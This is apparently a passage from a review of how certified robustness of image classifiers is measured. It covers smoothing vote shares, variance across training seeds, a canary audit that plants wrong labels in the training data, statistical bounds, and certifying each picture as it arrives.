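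The distribution of vote shares lets a reader work out the score for another setting without running the network. For example, with 100 votes, an error rate of 0.01 and σ = 1.0, a radius of 0.5 requires about 81% of the votes. Sun and colleagues' network reaches that share on 31.6% of pictures, so this is its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% in the standard setting. Better reporting shows how much of a difference in scores comes from the certification settings, but the scores are still lower bounds and do not rank networks by worst-case accuracy.

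Voráček explains that the usual error rate of 0.001 limits how often the procedure fails over many repetitions, and is not the probability that one finished certificate is false. If the evaluator stops sampling early, the report should give the stopping rule. In one of Voráček's CIFAR-10 tests, deciding whether a picture had a certificate at radius 0.5 took 531 votes on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. Such a test shows only whether a picture is certified at the chosen radius, so its results should not be used to calculate an average radius.

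Computing time also limits how many pictures researchers test. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with 100,000 votes each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically use 1% of them, or 500 pictures. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A report should state how the researchers chose the subset, use the same pictures for every model, and count the pictures that only one model certified. Abstentions must stay in the total, since leaving them out would overstate the guarantee, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out.

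Results can vary even more across training runs than across test subsets. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks without adversarial training, changing only the random seed. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. When they ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the share certified as robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

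Run-to-run variation depends on the method, so Le and Cao go too far in concluding that the gains in 11 earlier papers, none above 9.85 points, are probably unconvincing. Across Sun and colleagues' three runs at σ = 0.5, for example, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. Still, the MNIST result is a serious warning against comparing ordinarily trained networks using a single run of each.

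### Training pictures with the wrong label

An average can also hide a small group of inputs on which a model is especially fragile. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller look for such weaknesses by planting examples in the training data. They borrow the idea from privacy audits, where researchers call planted examples canaries. Their main experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

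1. Train a reference network on the original data, and find the wrong label that it rates highest for each training picture.
2. Estimate how far a change within the budget could shrink the gap m(x) between the scores of the true label and that wrong label:

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

3. Take the 1% of pictures with the lowest estimates, 500 in all, and replace their true labels with those wrong labels, leaving the pictures unchanged.
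4. Train the defended network on the modified data, and keep only the canaries to which it gives the planted label.
5. Run 20 steps of PGD towards the true label, and count how often a change within the budget restores it.

A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training learned the wrong label planted on 67.4% of the canaries. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 restored the true label for 91.10% of those. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on only 36.82% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly.

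These two percentages measure different events. The ordinary attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, while the canary attack undoes a mistake that the researchers planted. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" still resembles the many correctly labelled cats in the training set, so it is unsurprising that a small change can restore "cat". Jung and Szyller also chose the canaries because they were close to a boundary between labels, and took them from the training set instead of the test set.

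A control experiment in the appendix helps separate these effects. For each canary, Jung and Szyller chose a training picture that had not been relabelled but had the same true label and a similar estimate s(x). The network gave 23.8% of these controls the reference network's highest-rated wrong label, and the attack restored the true label for 99.16% of those. The mean change needed was 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. Relabelling therefore made the mistakes more common but not easier to undo.

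The controls show that similar weak points exist among ordinary pictures, but not that an ordinary picture is as easy to attack as a canary. To test that, Jung and Szyller would need to run the ordinary attack on the controls that the network classified correctly.

The audit also appears to distinguish between defences with similar ordinary scores. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified pictures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

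| Training method | Ordinary attack success | Planted label learned | True label restored, of those learned | True label restored, of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

TRADES looks much better than the others if the score includes only the canaries each network learned, but not if it includes all of them. The recovery rate depends partly on how firmly a network memorises the planted labels. In another experiment, showing the network ten copies of each canary instead of one raised the share learned from 25.0% to 60.2% and lowered the recovery rate from 65.60% to 35.88%.

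Jung and Szyller also audited randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that combines interval bounds with linear relaxation. With 1% canaries, the attack restored the true label for 26.92% of the learned canaries under smoothing and 31.71% under CROWN-IBP. No such change fell within a canary's certified radius with either 1% or 5% canaries, so the audit found no certificate violations. This tests the certification code only lightly, since even the largest run covered only about 1,500 learned canaries and used one kind of attack.

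The guarantee for a particular picture can be far from the average. Under smoothing, the mean certified radius was 0.449 for regular pictures but 0.061 for canaries, which are pictures planted with wrong labels. For CROWN-IBP, the mean ℓ∞ radii were 0.0459 and 0.0090, or about 11.7/255 and 2.3/255. Jung and Szyller treat the smaller radii as weaker guarantees, but the certificate for a learned canary covers the wrong label, so a small radius is not obviously a fault.

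### From tested pictures to new ones

Attack accuracy and certified accuracy are both averages over test pictures. "Worst-case" refers to the worst change to each picture, not the worst picture, so a model can score high and still fail on every member of a small group. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that never learns some difficult faces. Reporting scores for each class or group would reveal such failures if the evaluator knew which groups to check.

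Each certificate is also local. It covers the changes around one tested picture, and provides no guarantee for a different photograph of the same object. What carries over to new pictures is the estimated share that would have certificates. If Â is the certified accuracy on n randomly chosen test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the certified accuracy A over the whole distribution satisfies

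$$A\ \ge\ \hat A-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 pictures and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 8.3 points, so a measured 60% supports a claim of at least 51.7%. The new pictures must come from the same distribution, and the researchers must not have used the test pictures to choose the model. The inequality does not identify which new pictures would have certificates.

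### Certifying each picture as it arrives

A system can find out by running the certifier on every picture it receives. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that returns its label only if the certifier proves it stable within ε, and otherwise abstains or passes the picture to a person:

$$F^{\perp}(x)=\begin{cases}F(x)&\text{if the certificate at }x\text{ covers }\varepsilon,\\ \perp&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

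Suppose an adversary has changed an image by at most ε. The original is then within ε of the received image, so a certificate of radius ε around the received image also covers the original, and the classifier must give both the same label. The adversary can therefore get a wrong answer accepted only if the classifier would have mislabelled the original too.

Cullen and colleagues object that adversarial examples can themselves have certificates. This is consistent with the guarantee, because an adversary who exceeds ε may move an image well inside the region of a wrong label. The system cannot detect this from the certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, notes that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at prediction time, which no current method has.

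If a system abstains whenever the certified radius is below ε, an attacker can also make it abstain on pictures it would otherwise answer correctly. By the half-space argument, a change of length d can reduce the ideal certified radius under randomised smoothing by at most d. A picture therefore needs a starting radius of 2ε to guarantee a radius of ε under attack. Sampling error aside, with a budget of 0.25, a system using Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 would correctly answer 61% of unattacked pictures. It could guarantee correct answers under attack for only 42%, the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

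An adversary can make the system abstain as often as possible, and Mangal and colleagues warn that failed checks can make a model less useful. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use certified radii to rule out places to search, so they recommend showing the radii only to trusted users.

Smoothing is also too slow for this use, according to Mangal and colleagues, who prefer networks with a known Lipschitz bound K, which limits how fast the gap between two output scores can change as the input changes. If the smallest gap between the winning score and any other is Δ, the prediction stays the same for every input less than Δ/K away. Developers can compute K in advance, so each certificate needs only one run through the network.

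Two recent methods replace the slow smoothing certificate with a fast estimate. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates the resulting radii on held-out data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) runs the full certifier on a calibration set, then sets a threshold for a fast test that needs only one noisy copy of each new picture. The threshold limits how often the fast test approves a picture that the full certifier would reject. That limit holds only on average for pictures like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any one picture. An adversary may also send pictures on which the fast test fails more often.
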